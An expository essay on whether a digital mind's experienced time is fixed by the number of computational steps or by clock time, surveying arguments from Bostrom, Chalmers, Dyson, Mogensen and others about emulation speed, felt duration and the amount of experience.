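# Whether experienced time is fixed by computational steps or by clock time

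## What it means to run a mind faster or slower

Subjective duration is how long an experience seems to last to the one who has it, as opposed to how long it lasts by the clock. In humans the two rarely differ much, because all human brains work at roughly the same speed. They could differ far more in a digital mind, meaning a mind produced by running a computer program. An operator could move the program to a faster machine, slow it down, stop it overnight, or run it for a few milliseconds at a time between other jobs. Philosophers disagree about what would then determine how long the mind's experiences last, and some doubt that the question has an answer. Much of the discussion concerns brain emulations, or "uploads", which are programs that copy the workings of a particular brain. Whether such a program would have experiences is disputed, but discussions of duration usually assume that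 it would.

### A thousand times faster

The best-known illustration is in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), which imagines an upload that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the ordinary world through a video camera. Somebody drops a coffee mug. The fall from table height takes about 0.4 seconds, or nearly seven minutes for the upload, and the mug seems to hang in the air while the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails. One second by the clock corresponds to about 17 minutes of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky call subjective time. At a million times the speed of a brain, they calculate, a subjective year would pass every 31 seconds.

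In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think speeds of this order are likely, given enough hardware. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and they infer that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people do. They are sensibly cautious in saying thousands rather than millions, because a processor may need a great many ticks to advance an emulated brain by one millisecond, so the speed-up is not simply the ratio of the two rates.

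Suppose a court sentences the fast upload to four years in prison. Four calendar years would be four thousand years for the prisoner, while four subjective years would be over in a day and a half. For such cases, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which holds that where the duration of an experience has basic normative significance, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts." They say they formulate the principle without arguing for it. The principle settles only which of the two durations matters, and this report asks whether there are two at all, with one growing in proportion to the speed of the program.

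### What a program leaves open about time

Part of the assumption's appeal comes from how computer scientists describe a computation. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) gives the classic description. Turing's machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, one of which it scans at any moment. Turing called the combination of the state, the symbols on the tape and the position of the scanned square the complete configuration. A "move" is the change from one complete configuration to the next.

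Turing's first example is a machine that prints 010101… without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a version with two states. In state q₁ the machine prints 0, moves one square to the right and goes into q₂; in q₂ it prints 1, moves right and returns to q₁. Starting from a blank tape, its history runs:

(q₁, blank) → (q₂, 0) → (q₁, 01) → (q₂, 010) → …

Formally, a Turing machine is a set of states Q, a set of symbols Σ, a starting state s, and a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q, which takes the current state and symbol to a new symbol, a direction of movement and a new state. The transition function determines which configuration follows which, but nothing in the definition specifies how long a move takes. A machine would carry out the same computation whether its moves all took equal time or the first took a microsecond and the second a century.

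Copeland, in *Accelerating Turing Machines* (2002), points out that neither Turing nor Emil Post, who described a very similar device in the same year as Turing, specified how long the basic operations take. Copeland therefore considers a machine whose first operation takes one moment, the second half a moment, the third a quarter, and so on. The running total never reaches two moments, so the machine performs infinitely many operations in a finite time. It still meets the definition of a Turing machine, whether or not physics would permit such a device.

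Durations matter in some models of computation. Copeland notes that the duration of each operation is critical in the networks of simple on-off units that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943, and Turing in 1948, and that a central clock keeps the units of Turing's networks in step. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) therefore go a little too far when they write, in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, that physical time has no role in models of digital computation, which count steps. Even so, the units of a clocked network only have to change together, so making every tick ten times longer would leave the order of its states unchanged.

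### Clock time, model time and execution speed

Running a program on a physical machine therefore adds a schedule to the program. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in successive generations by a fixed rule, is a simple example. *Simulating space and time* (2010) describes a game that takes twenty minutes to reach a certain state on one computer and two seconds on a faster one. Suppose the game reaches that state after 12,000 generations.

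| | Slower computer | Faster computer |
|---|---|---|
| Model time | 12,000 generations | 12,000 generations |
| Execution speed | 10 generations per second | 6,000 generations per second |
| Clock time | 20 minutes | 2 seconds |

Clock time is what an ordinary clock beside the computer would measure. Model time is the time variable inside the simulation. Execution speed is the amount of model time, or the number of computational steps, that the computer completes per unit of clock time. At a steady speed, clock time equals model time divided by execution speed. Suppose a computer runs 12,000 generations of a simulation in two seconds. If the operator stops it for an hour at generation 5,000, the run takes an hour and two seconds of clock time, but the model time is still 12,000 generations.

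For a brain emulation, the natural unit of model time is the simulated millisecond, but the number of steps per simulated millisecond can vary. An emulator that advances the brain by a tenth of a millisecond at each update needs 10,000 updates to simulate one second. If the interval is half as long, it needs 20,000. Model time is also in one respect only a label, since a programmer could call each generation of Life a year without changing anything that happens on the grid. If something inside the computer measures experience, it is not obviously either model time or the number of steps.

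### Computational functionalism

Drawing conclusions about experience from facts about programs requires a theory of mind. The usual one in this debate is computational functionalism, the view that the right computational organisation is enough for a given experience, whatever the system is made of. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish this view from functionalism in general, which defines a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states and leaves open whether those relations are computational. A functionalist might hold, for instance, that pain requires particular effects on hormones, which data processing alone would not supply. On their analysis, computational functionalism rests on three separately contestable claims: that a computer could in principle simulate the relevant dynamics of the brain,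 that the simulation is feasible on hardware somebody could build, and that it preserves whatever organisation mental states depend on.

Timing raises a problem mainly for the last of these. If the organisation that matters is only the order of state transitions, a slow run preserves it as well as a fast one, so speed seems to make no difference to the experience. That conclusion does not follow if the organisation also includes how long the transitions take. Campero and colleagues think a computational functionalist could accept this addition. They cite work on real-time computing, where finishing at the right moment is part of the task, and conclude that including timing in computation goes against the letter of some definitions of the view but not against its spirit. A computational functionalist can therefore still think that speed matters, but this requires a richer account of computation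 than Turing's.

### Judged duration, felt duration and amount

"How long did it last for you?" can be a question about judged duration or felt duration. Judged duration is how long a person believes an experience lasted, and that belief can be wrong. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen describes someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes before, during and ever after that it lasted no more than five. Felt duration is the conscious feel of time passing at some rate, as when an afternoon drags. There is some evidence that the two are psychologically distinct. Mogensen cites studies by Droit-Volet and colleagues in which people's reports that time was passing quickly or slowly were unrelated to their estimates of how long a sound lasted, for sounds of up to about half a minute. For longer periods, the two were related. Nearly all the published psychology of time perception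 concerns judged duration, so evidence about felt duration is thin.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish subjective time from a person's judgement of how much time has passed. A person may think it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two, and a stimulant may make it seem that more time has passed than really has. They think such a drug probably makes the brain move between more thoughts, spending less subjective time on each, without much changing the speed of basic neural computation.

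"Faster" and "slower" cannot refer to felt duration, at least in the everyday sense of time dragging or flying. Mogensen observes that time would presumably seem to pass neither quickly nor slowly to any mind perceiving the world in its normal way, whether it is a human, a hummingbird or a high-speed emulation. If fast and slow minds differ in felt duration, the difference must be something other than time seeming to drag or fly. Mogensen proposes finding the psychological variables that make time feel unusually fast or slow within one person, then asking whether their normal values vary between kinds of mind.

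Bostrom and Yudkowsky seem to mean the amount of experience the upload lives through while the mug falls. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) list duration as one of the ways the quantity of experience can vary, and they equate duration with clock time multiplied by speed of computation. They accept that running a computation at twice the speed, in half the clock time, therefore yields the same quantity and quality of experience. They put this forward tentatively, as a proposition for discussion. The formula expresses the assumption behind the mug example clearly, but it gives no independent reason to believe it.

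Authors use the same terms differently. In the forum thread *Sentience and clock speed*, which began with a post by Tomasik (2011), Pablo Stafforini suggested that running a program at another speed would change the subjective duration of a pain but not its quantity, since only its "density" would differ. Bostrom and Shulman would say that the subjective duration would not change either, but this disagreement may be only about wording.

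### Three questions about speed

Running a digital mind faster or slower might change what its experience is like, how much experience there is, or whether there is any at all. Speed might affect some of these and not others. Mogensen describes a woman, Simone, whose nervous system is recorded in full detail throughout her life and then simulated at various speeds, so that one run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that every run feels exactly the same from the inside, but denies that the lives must therefore be equally good or bad as far as their experiences go. On this view, even if speed doesn't change what the experience is like, it doesn't follow that every run contains the same amount of it. Someone else might hold that a very slow run contains no experience, but that speed makes no difference of any kind above some threshold.

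It also matters what the mind is connected to. If an upload lives in a simulated world that runs on the same computer, the two speed up together. The simulated mug falls in the same number of steps at any execution speed, so the upload has nothing to compare with that would reveal a change. *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) includes a lemma that a computer running a closed simulation with conscious agents in it can be arbitrarily slow, because the agents perceive time only relative to other events in the simulation. The lemma assumes that slowing the computer leaves the agents conscious, which is one of the points in dispute.

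For the upload with the video camera, changing the speed also changes the inputs. If the camera delivers 30 frames a second, an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain goes through more than half a minute of model time between frames. A slower copy watching the same mug would receive different inputs at each stage of its processing, so the two copies would pass through different computational states rather than run the same computation at two speeds. To make them run the same computation, the operator would have to record the scene and play it to the fast upload at a thousand times normal speed, and the mug would then appear to drop in the ordinary way. The mug that hangs in the air is therefore a poor test of whether speed alone alters experience. If having experiences at all requires keeping pace with one's surroundings, that is a further difficulty for a mind connected to the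 world, but not for a closed one.

Four views about duration differ on these cases. On the step view, the sequence of computational states fixes subjective duration, however fast the states follow one another, so the upload has nearly seven minutes of experience while the mug falls. The clock-time view measures the amount of experience by the clock time it fills, so the upload has 0.4 seconds' worth, however much happens in it. On the no-metric view, experience has no intrinsic felt length, so neither figure describes such a length. On the physical-process view, experience depends on features of the physical process, perhaps including its timing, that a program does not capture, so the upload might have quite different experiences from the original brain, or none.

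## The argument that execution speed cannot change what a mind experiences

The case for the step view is easiest to make for a closed simulation, in which a mind and its surroundings speed up and slow down together. It runs as follows:

1. A fast run and a slow run of the same closed simulation go through the same computational states in the same order.
2. Every thought, memory and report that occurs inside the simulation on one run therefore occurs at the same point in the sequence on the other.
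3. What a mind experiences depends only on which states it goes through and in what order.
4. So the mind has the same experiences at any execution speed.

The first premise is true more or less by construction, on two conditions. If the program uses random numbers, both runs must use the same ones. The program also must not read the computer's clock, because its states would then depend on how fast it was running.

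The second premise assumes that thoughts and memories, including beliefs about time, consist of computational states. Many people accept this even if they doubt that experience consists of such states. Suppose a simulated woman spends a morning gardening, looks at her kitchen clock and judges that she was outside for three hours. She will make the same judgment on every run, whether the computer takes three hours or ten seconds. The argument's conclusion follows from the first and third premises alone, but the second makes the third easier to believe, since nothing the woman could remember or notice would give her a reason to think that her experience differed between runs.

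Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Computational functionalists will accept it if they think the relevant organisation includes the order of states but not their durations. Everyone else needs an argument for it, and the best known involves replacing a brain piece by piece.

### Replacing neurons with chips

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends a principle of organisational invariance, according to which any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same quality. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on inputs from outside. "Fine-grained"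 means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient.

Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon system called Robot shares Chalmers's organisation but has no experience at all. Chalmers imagines a series of systems between himself and Robot, in which chips that do the same local jobs replace more and more neurons. Everyone in the series is watching a basketball game between players in bright red and yellow uniforms, and everyone says the same things about it. Along the series, experience must either fade gradually or stop abruptly. If it stopped abruptly, replacing a single neuron could eliminate a whole field of experience, and Chalmers points out that the known laws of nature contain no brute discontinuities of that kind.

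If the experience faded, a system about halfway along the series, called Joe, would see only a faint pink. Joe has the same organisation as Chalmers, so he would still report a bright red and, at least if judgement is a matter of function, would judge that he was seeing it. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that the experience never faded.

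A second argument concerns what the experience is like. If the silicon system saw blue where Chalmers sees red, two systems somewhere in the series would differ in at most a tenth of their make-up and still see noticeably different colours. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in one person's head, next to the neural version, with a switch between them. Each flip would change the colour the person saw when looking at an apple, but the person would notice nothing, even while paying full attention.

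Zuboff, in *What Is a Mind?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a thought experiment. A surgeon secretly replaces the left half of someone's visual cortex, which handles the right side of the visual field, with a device that sends the rest of the brain exactly the impulses it would have received anyway. The person goes on treating both sides of the scene as looking alike. Zuboff thinks it absurd that the two sides could look radically different to someone who could never think, say or do anything to show it.

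Chalmers offers these thought experiments as plausibility arguments, not proofs. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, suggests that as chips replace neurons, it gradually becomes indeterminate whether the system still has a brain, and with it whether the system still has the original vivid experience. On this view, the system never determinately has a duller experience, so Joe isn't mistaken about a faded one. The reply assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity has a particular holistic structure, both of which Mogensen calls plausible but controversial. Mogensen also reports Ned Block's objection that something is wrong with Joe, because the processes he uses to examine his own experience are misfiring. Someone who believes that neurons matter can therefore reject Chalmers's argument, but has to accept contestable claims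 to do so.

### What the replacement argument assumes about timing

A chip that replaces a neuron in a living brain has to fire when that neuron would have fired. If it responded a thousand times faster, its signals would reach neighbouring neurons too early and the pattern of activity would break down. Every system in Chalmers's series, including Robot, therefore runs at the speed of an ordinary brain, and Zuboff's gadget has to match the timing of neurons too. If the argument succeeds, it shows that silicon running at neural speed has the experiences of a brain, but not directly what the same silicon would experience if it ran faster.

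The principle's wording leaves open whether it applies to a fast emulation. Chalmers requires two systems with the same organisation to be in corresponding states "at the time in question". He adds this to exclude a sleeping twin, who has the same organisation but not the same experiences, and doesn't mention speed there. Mogensen restates the requirement as corresponding states at corresponding times. If corresponding times are equal clock readings, a fast emulation doesn't share the brain's organisation in the required sense, and the principle doesn't apply to it. If they are equal positions in the sequence of states, the principle does apply, but it then covers more than the neuron thought experiments support.

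The reasoning can be adapted to fill this gap. Suppose an emulation of a woman at the basketball game runs in a closed simulation, and an operator slowly turns a dial until the whole simulation runs a thousand times faster. At every setting she thinks and says the same things in the same order. If her experience faded along the way, at some setting she would call the uniforms bright red while seeing something dull, and she would be as badly mistaken as Joe. If it vanished suddenly at 412 times normal speed, there would be no obvious reason why it happened at that speed. And if red turned into blue at high speed, the operator could turn the dial back and forth and repeatedly change the colours she experienced without her noticing.

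Anyone persuaded by the neuron argument has much the same reason to accept this one. This one is weaker in one respect, because a cut-off speed would look less arbitrary if a theory of consciousness gave a physical reason for it, such as that some process in the brain has to last a certain number of milliseconds.

The argument also applies to slower execution, and at very low speeds its conclusion is harder to accept. *The hard problem and the measurement problem* replaces the computer with a wind-driven wooden mechanism that runs the same simulation by reading and carving Xs and Os in sand, perhaps advancing it by a tenth of a second every thousand years. If neither speed nor material makes a difference, a simulated person who slams a finger in a door feels the same pain there as on a supercomputer. The paper presents this as a step towards showing that classical physics cannot explain consciousness,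 so it uses the invariance argument but does not defend the step view. A defender of that view has to accept the conclusion about the sand or explain why speed starts to matter at some point.

### Simone's recorded life

Mogensen thinks many people find the welfare version of the argument persuasive because of cases like Simone's, in which engineers simulate a woman's recorded life at different speeds. Nanoprobes scattered through Simone's nervous system at birth record its activity down to the molecular level until she dies. The engineers then change only the hardware's clock speed between runs, so every run carries out the same computations. Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of, in which case each run produces a new person who has all of Simone's experiences.

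If Simone lived for eighty years and a run of her life takes fifty minutes, a day of toothache passes in about a tenth of a second of clock time. Yet no copy of Simone could tell from her own experience how fast her run was going.

Mogensen reconstructs the defenders' argument as two claims. The first is that the part of Simone's lifetime welfare that depends only on how her experiences feel is the same on every run. The second is that the best explanation for this is that pains and pleasures count according to how long they feel, not how long they last by the clock. Mogensen is willing to grant the second claim if the first is true. Two possible reasons for the first are that Simone cannot tell the runs apart and that they carry out the same computation, which correspond roughly to the second and third premises of the numbered argument. Mogensen rejects both as reasons to think the welfare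 is equal.

The conclusion of the numbered argument is that Simone's copies have the same experiences. The defenders in Mogensen's version go further and conclude that a tenth of a second of toothache is as bad as a day of it.

### Dyson's scaling hypothesis

A claim of the same form has been part of physics since the 1970s. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, asks whether life could continue for ever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. Creatures in a very cold environment would have to live very slowly, and Dyson needed a rule for how slowly. He began by assuming, as a working hypothesis, that consciousness depends on the structure of the molecules in a brain and not on the particular substance. He then proposed what he called the Biological Scaling Hypothesis. Suppose somebody copies a living creature, quantum state by quantum state, so that

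H_c = λUHU⁻¹

Here H is the creature's Hamiltonian, the operator that represents its total energy and governs how its quantum state changes over time, and H_c is the copy's Hamiltonian. U is a unitary operator that matches each state of the original with a state of the copy, and λ is a positive number. According to the hypothesis, if the original's environment has temperature T and the copy's has temperature λT, the copy is alive and "subjectively identical to the original creature", and all its vital functions run at λ times the original speed.

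Dyson says only that the structure of the Schrödinger equation makes this plausible, but the part about speed takes one line to derive. If the original starts in state ψ(0), then after time t it is in the state

ψ(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) ψ(0)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Let the copy start in the matching state, Uψ(0). After time t its state is

e^(−iH_c t/ħ) Uψ(0) = U e^(−iHλt/ħ) U⁻¹Uψ(0) = Uψ(λt)

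In the first step, U and U⁻¹ move outside the exponential because the pairs of them between successive factors of H cancel. So at time t, the copy is in the counterpart of the state that the original reached at time λt. If λ is one half, the copy takes two hours to go through the states that match the original's first hour, in the same order.

The condition on temperature keeps a physical creature's surroundings in proportion, as closing the simulation does for a digital mind. Multiplying the Hamiltonian by λ also multiplies every gap between the copy's energy levels by λ. How easily heat pushes a system across a gap depends on the gap divided by the temperature, so a copy with all its gaps halved would suffer much more thermal disruption unless the temperature of its environment were halved too. The hypothesis therefore compares different copies, each adapted to its own temperature. Dyson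 warns that it doesn't describe a single snake cooling down, because the snake's metabolic rate changes exponentially with temperature, not in proportion to it.

Dyson infers that the appropriate measure of time as a creature experiences it is not clock time t but

u(t) = f ∫₀ᵗ θ(t′) dt′

where θ(t′) is the creature's temperature at time t′ and f is 1/(300 kelvin-seconds), which makes u a pure number. For a human being, at about 300 kelvin, u goes up by one every second, and Dyson calls each unit a moment of consciousness. A creature living at 3 kelvin would have one such moment every hundred seconds.

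Cooling down is not enough for the creatures to survive, because they could not radiate away their waste heat fast enough. Dyson therefore lets them hibernate for a growing share of the time and counts only their active periods towards subjective time, u. In his worked example, u grows as the fourth root of clock time, so clock time must increase sixteenfold for u to double. Subjective time still grows without limit, but the total energy required is finite. A society as complex as present-day humanity would need about as much as the sun radiates in eight hours.

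Dyson's copy matches the original in every quantum state, so nobody has to decide which computational steps count. However, the derivation shows only that the states match. Dyson assumes that the copy is "subjectively identical", and this assumption amounts to the third premise with quantum states in place of computational ones. He describes the hypothesis as purely theoretical and currently untestable.

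### Two brains, one twice as fast

The same argument can be made without quantum mechanics or any theory of computation. Imagine two identical brains that go through the same physical events, but the second does so twice as fast. Its nerve signals travel at double speed, the intervals between firings are half as long, and the senses deliver information at twice the rate. It is hard to see why the second brain should have different experiences, whether or not brains compute anything.

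This version is in some ways stronger than Simone's case. An opponent of the computational version can object that Turing's definition leaves out durations only because it is an abstraction, and that a mind may depend on something it leaves out. That objection doesn't apply to the two brains, which consist of physical events with definite durations. The ratios between those durations are also the same. If one neuron fires a fifth of the way between two firings of another, it does so in both brains, so both have the relative timing required by a theory on which experience depends on rhythm or synchrony. The opponent has to claim that absolute durations matter, for instance that a rhythm of 40 cycles per second contributes something to experience that a rhythm of 80 does not, even when everything around the faster rhythm is also twice as fast.

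The argument also covers only a uniform change of speed, so it does not apply to a program that runs in irregular bursts or carries out its steps in a scrambled order. The second brain may also be physically impossible. In Dyson's terms λ would be 2, so the energies of all its chemical bonds would have to double, which could not happen in ordinary tissue. A defender can reply that an account of consciousness should not depend on whether anyone could build such a brain.

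### Who accepts the argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec goes furthest among the writers who treat experience as independent of execution speed. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, an essay on the website Telepolis, he holds that interrupting a simulation and continuing it on a completely different kind of computer would not disturb its inhabitants' mental activity. He says much the same about running a program slowly, quickly or intermittently, since the relationships inside the simulation stay the same. In *Existence as Ascription*, he adds that an interpretation connects the inner experience to the machine stepping through its states. A reader can accept the argument about speed without accepting this further claim, because the argument requires only that the states actually occur, and in the right order.

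The economist Robin Hanson mostly takes the view for granted. *The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book about a society of brain emulations, or "ems", measures their lives in subjective time. According to its summary, ems could afford to save a backup copy of themselves every five subjective minutes, and the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes the result as some ems living whole lifetimes while others are starting a single thought. Bryan Caplan, in a critical review on Econlib (2016), complains that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". The complaint seems fair about time, since measuring a fast em's life in subjective minutes assumes that experienced time depends on computation rather than the clock.

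Shulman and Bostrom are more guarded. They write that if a digital mind experiences thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, "it seems" that subjective time is the right measure of such things as the well-being gained from a longer life. Their hedge is about which kind of time matters for well-being. They say much less about whether a faster computer gives a mind more subjective years per calendar year, which the invariance argument would have to help show.

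### From the same experiences to the same amount

If all its premises are true, the argument shows that a mind has the same sequence of experiences at every execution speed. This includes the same beliefs about how long things took and, if felt duration is part of what an experience is like, the same felt durations. The argument doesn't show that every run contains the same amount of experience. Two orchestras can play the same notes in the same order, one in sixty minutes and the other in seventy. Both performances have the same number of bars, but we can't tell from the score whether the amount of music should be measured in bars or in minutes.

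The step view therefore needs a further premise:

5. The amount of experience in a run depends only on the sequence of experiences it contains, and not on the clock time that the sequence fills.

The replacement argument gives this premise little support, even when adapted to speed. That argument relies on the claim that a rational mind is implausible if it is badly wrong about what it is experiencing. A fast emulation isn't wrong in that way if it doesn't know that its hour took 3.6 seconds by the clock outside, just as a person isn't irrational for not knowing the clock speed of a computer in another room. If changing the speed changes only the amount of experience, all the emulation's judgements about what its experience is like can still be correct.

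Mogensen notes that Bostrom suggested in 2006 that Joe, with half his neurons replaced, might have experiences of exactly the same quality as the original person but less of them, in the sense that there is more pain when more people are in pain. Mogensen doubts that this answers Chalmers, but someone who thinks a slow run contains more pain than a fast one could draw the same distinction between quality and quantity.

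Dyson relies on something like the fifth premise when he infers from the creatures being subjectively identical that u measures experienced time. An hour of the original's life corresponds to two hours of the half-speed copy's, and u is the same for both. Bostrom and Shulman build the same premise into their formula for duration. A defender might argue that a difference Simone could never detect cannot be a difference in her experience, but that assumes a mind must be able to notice how much experience it is having.

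## The argument that experience lasts as long as the process takes

The clock-time view contradicts the step view's fifth premise, that the amount of experience in a run depends only on the sequence of experiences. On this view, an experience is an event, like a thunderstorm, and lasts from when it starts until it ends. If a digital mind has a headache from noon until one o'clock, the headache lasts an hour, however many steps the program runs in that time.

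For pains and pleasures the view comes with a natural formula, which Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, considers naive but intuitively powerful. If I(t) is the intensity of a pain at clock time t, the amount of pain between times a and b is

A = ∫ₐᵇ I(t) dt

At a constant intensity, two hours of pain is therefore twice as much pain as one hour. Lee notes that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin developed a measure of this kind in 1997 to separate how much pain an episode contained from how bad people later judged it to be. For example, people might rate their pain at intervals during the episode, and a researcher would add up the ratings over time.

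Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) describes and then rejects an argument for measuring pain by clock time. A five-minute pain is five one-minute pains in a row, and a ten-minute pain is ten of them. More pain is worse than less, so the ten-minute pain is worse. The objection is that more pain is worse only if everything else is equal, which it isn't if time seems to pass at different rates during the two pains. A similar reply applies to Simone, the woman whose recorded life engineers simulate at different speeds. A minute of toothache on a slow run contains far less thought and perception than a minute on a fast one. The two sides disagree about whether that difference affects the amount of pain, so counting minutes cannot settle the dispute.

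The clock-time view also assumes that when a program slows down, its experiences stretch over the longer period. Although Kalish favours subjective time as the measure of well-being, *The Subject in Subjective Time* gives a reason to accept this assumption. If every process in a person's brain were slowed down during a conversation but their experience kept its usual pace, the experience would run ahead of the conversation, and they would seem to hear a question before anyone had asked it. Both sides can therefore agree about when the experiences happen and disagree only about how to measure them.

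### What Mogensen defends

Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* argues against measuring pain by subjective time, but its thesis is narrower than the clock-time view. It denies that a pain is worse for someone because it feels longer, if its intensity, clock duration and everything else of importance stay the same. In the 2023 working-paper version, Mogensen says that the paper gives no positive argument for clock time, though he thinks that measure is "a lot more plausible than it might initially appear." He also takes seriously the possibility that neither kind of duration matters in itself. Long pains might be worse because of some deeper property that usually accompanies length but isn't essentially about time. If all of Simone's copies shared that property, their lives would be equally good or bad even though felt duration was irrelevant.

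Clock time therefore gains support mainly by elimination. Mogensen argues that felt duration looks unimportant on the best available theories of it, and leaves anyone who disagrees to produce a better theory. One of these theories, from the philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips, is that people sense the speed of outside events relative to the speed of their own thoughts. It would explain why a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour reported that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. On this theory, the student's thoughts had sped up, so the outside world seemed slow.

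Mogensen finds this explanation plausible but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts move faster relative to outside events. Faster thinking might make the pain more intense, but then the pain would be worse because it was more intense. He draws a similar conclusion about theories that count discrete frames of experience.

Kalish replies that people who consider this example imagine a racing mind, in which some thoughts speed up while the rest of the mind carries on as before. They may not be imagining everything speeding up, including whatever does the perceiving. A fast run of Simone's life is much closer to that second case. Her simulated surroundings speed up too, so the ratio between her thoughts and the events around her stays the same. Even if Mogensen is right that the ratio doesn't matter, that leaves open whether a uniform change of speed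 does.

### Matching the moments of two lives

One reason to count the lives of Simone's copies as equally good or bad is that the copies cannot tell their runs apart. Mogensen asks what it means for two experiences to be indistinguishable when both are spread over time. Suppose someone has one minute of pain, along with false memories of five earlier minutes of it. At the end, that person may be unable to tell this from six minutes of real pain, but the six real minutes are clearly worse.

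To exclude such cases, Mogensen compares the experiences moment by moment. Two experiences are indistinguishable if the person could never know, from what either experience is like at a given moment, that it has a feature the other lacks at the corresponding moment. The false-memory case fails this test, because one person is in pain during the first five minutes and the other is not.

The test depends on which moments of the two runs are compared. One option is to start a clock at the beginning of each run and pair moments with the same reading. If one run of Simone's eighty years takes fifty minutes and another takes eighty years, then after twenty-five minutes the copy is forty years old in the first run and a newborn in the second. Those experiences are easy to tell apart, so on this pairing the runs are distinguishable. Another option is to pair moments by how much subjective time has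 passed, which matches the forty-year-olds with each other. Mogensen points out that each option assumes the kind of duration it would help to support.

A defender might try to avoid choosing. Perhaps two experiences are indistinguishable if there is any way at all of pairing their moments one to one so that the person couldn't tell the paired moments apart. Mogensen answers this with a very simple mind. It feels a pain of constant intensity for one second, remembers nothing from more than a few milliseconds ago, and then ceases to exist. Now suppose that the same mind feels the same constant pain for two seconds. Measure the shorter pain by the interval [0, 1] and the longer by [0, 2], and pair their moments by the rule

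f(t) = 2t

Each moment of the one-second pain corresponds to the moment equally far through the two-second pain, so the half-second point of the first matches the one-second point of the second. The mind could not tell any moment from the corresponding one, so the two pains count as indistinguishable. But the two-second pain seems worse, because it is just like the other at every moment and lasts twice as long.

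The pairing works because intervals of different lengths contain equally many points. It preserves the order of the moments and what each is like, but not the distances between them. If the pain has constant intensity I, the clock-time formula gives

∫₀² I dt = 2 ∫₀¹ I ds = 2I

where t = 2s, so each small interval ds in the shorter pain corresponds to an interval twice as long in the other. Two experiences can match perfectly moment by moment and still differ in amount.

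The example also raises a problem for Vacchablogga's own argument for subjective time. That argument relies on the principle that two experiences have the same intrinsic value if what it is like to have them is exactly the same. If what an experience is like depends only on what each moment is like, the principle implies that one second of the pain is as bad as two. If it also depends on how long the whole experience lasts, the argument needs a way to measure that length, which is the original point of dispute. Lee discusses a similar pair of pains but concludes that stretches of experience have no intrinsic felt length.

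### Whether the two-second pain favours the clock

The example refutes the claim that any one-to-one pairing is enough. It isn't evidence for the clock-time view, though, because Mogensen says only that one pain lasts longer on the clock, not what the mind is doing during the extra second. Suppose the mind is a program that needs 1,000 computational steps for the one-second pain. It could be in pain for two seconds by taking 2,000 steps at the same speed, or by taking the original 1,000 steps at half speed.

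| | One second | Two seconds, same speed | Two seconds, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational steps | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Amount of pain on the clock-time view | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Amount of pain on the step view | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If two seconds of pain take twice as many steps as one second, the pain lasts twice as long on both views. If the same steps run at half speed, the pain lasts longer only on the clock-time view, and the intuition that it is worse is just that view applied to a short example. Most people who imagine two seconds of pain probably imagine an ordinary mind working at its ordinary speed, in which twice as much happens in two seconds as in one, so their intuition doesn't favour either view.

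Mogensen makes a similar point about felt duration in the working paper. He imagines a mind that remembers nothing from even a second ago, and whose pains sometimes last one minute and sometimes two. The longer pains don't feel longer to it as a whole, but they are surely worse. He concludes that a defender of felt duration can agree that they are worse, by adding up the felt durations of the short parts of each pain. The defender can give the same reply about the two-second pain.

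Step theorists can also use their own pairing, which matches moments at the same position in the sequence of computational states. This pairs the forty-year-old copies of Simone with each other, and it leaves half of a 2,000-step pain without partners in a 1,000-step one. The pairing doesn't rely on clock time or felt time, so it avoids the charge of assuming the answer. But it doesn't show that two matched runs contain equal amounts of pain. That would require each step to contribute the same amount no matter how long it takes, and matching the steps is no evidence that it does.

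A pain during which nothing in the mind changes, if one is possible, would be harder for the step view to explain. Two seconds of it would still seem worse than one, but there would be no steps to count. Kalish lists static mental states of different lengths among the unsolved problems for measuring experience by subjective time. A computational functionalist would probably say that such a state involves no experience, because pain consists in processing and a static mind does none.

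### What a model of computation leaves out

Another reason for counting the copies' lives as equal is that they all carry out the same computation, and Turing's definition of a computation leaves out how long the steps take.

Mogensen objects that this mistakes a well-known limitation of the model for a discovery about minds. Critics of the computational theory of mind have long complained that it leaves out time, and its defenders usually reply that they can add assumptions about how long each operation takes in the brain. Both sides accept that a sequence of states alone is an incomplete account of thinking. Conscious experience also unfolds in time, so he thinks we should presume that any timeless model of its basis is incomplete too. Similarly, a metro map shows the order of the stations but not the distances between them, and it would be a mistake to infer that the distances make no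 difference to the journey.

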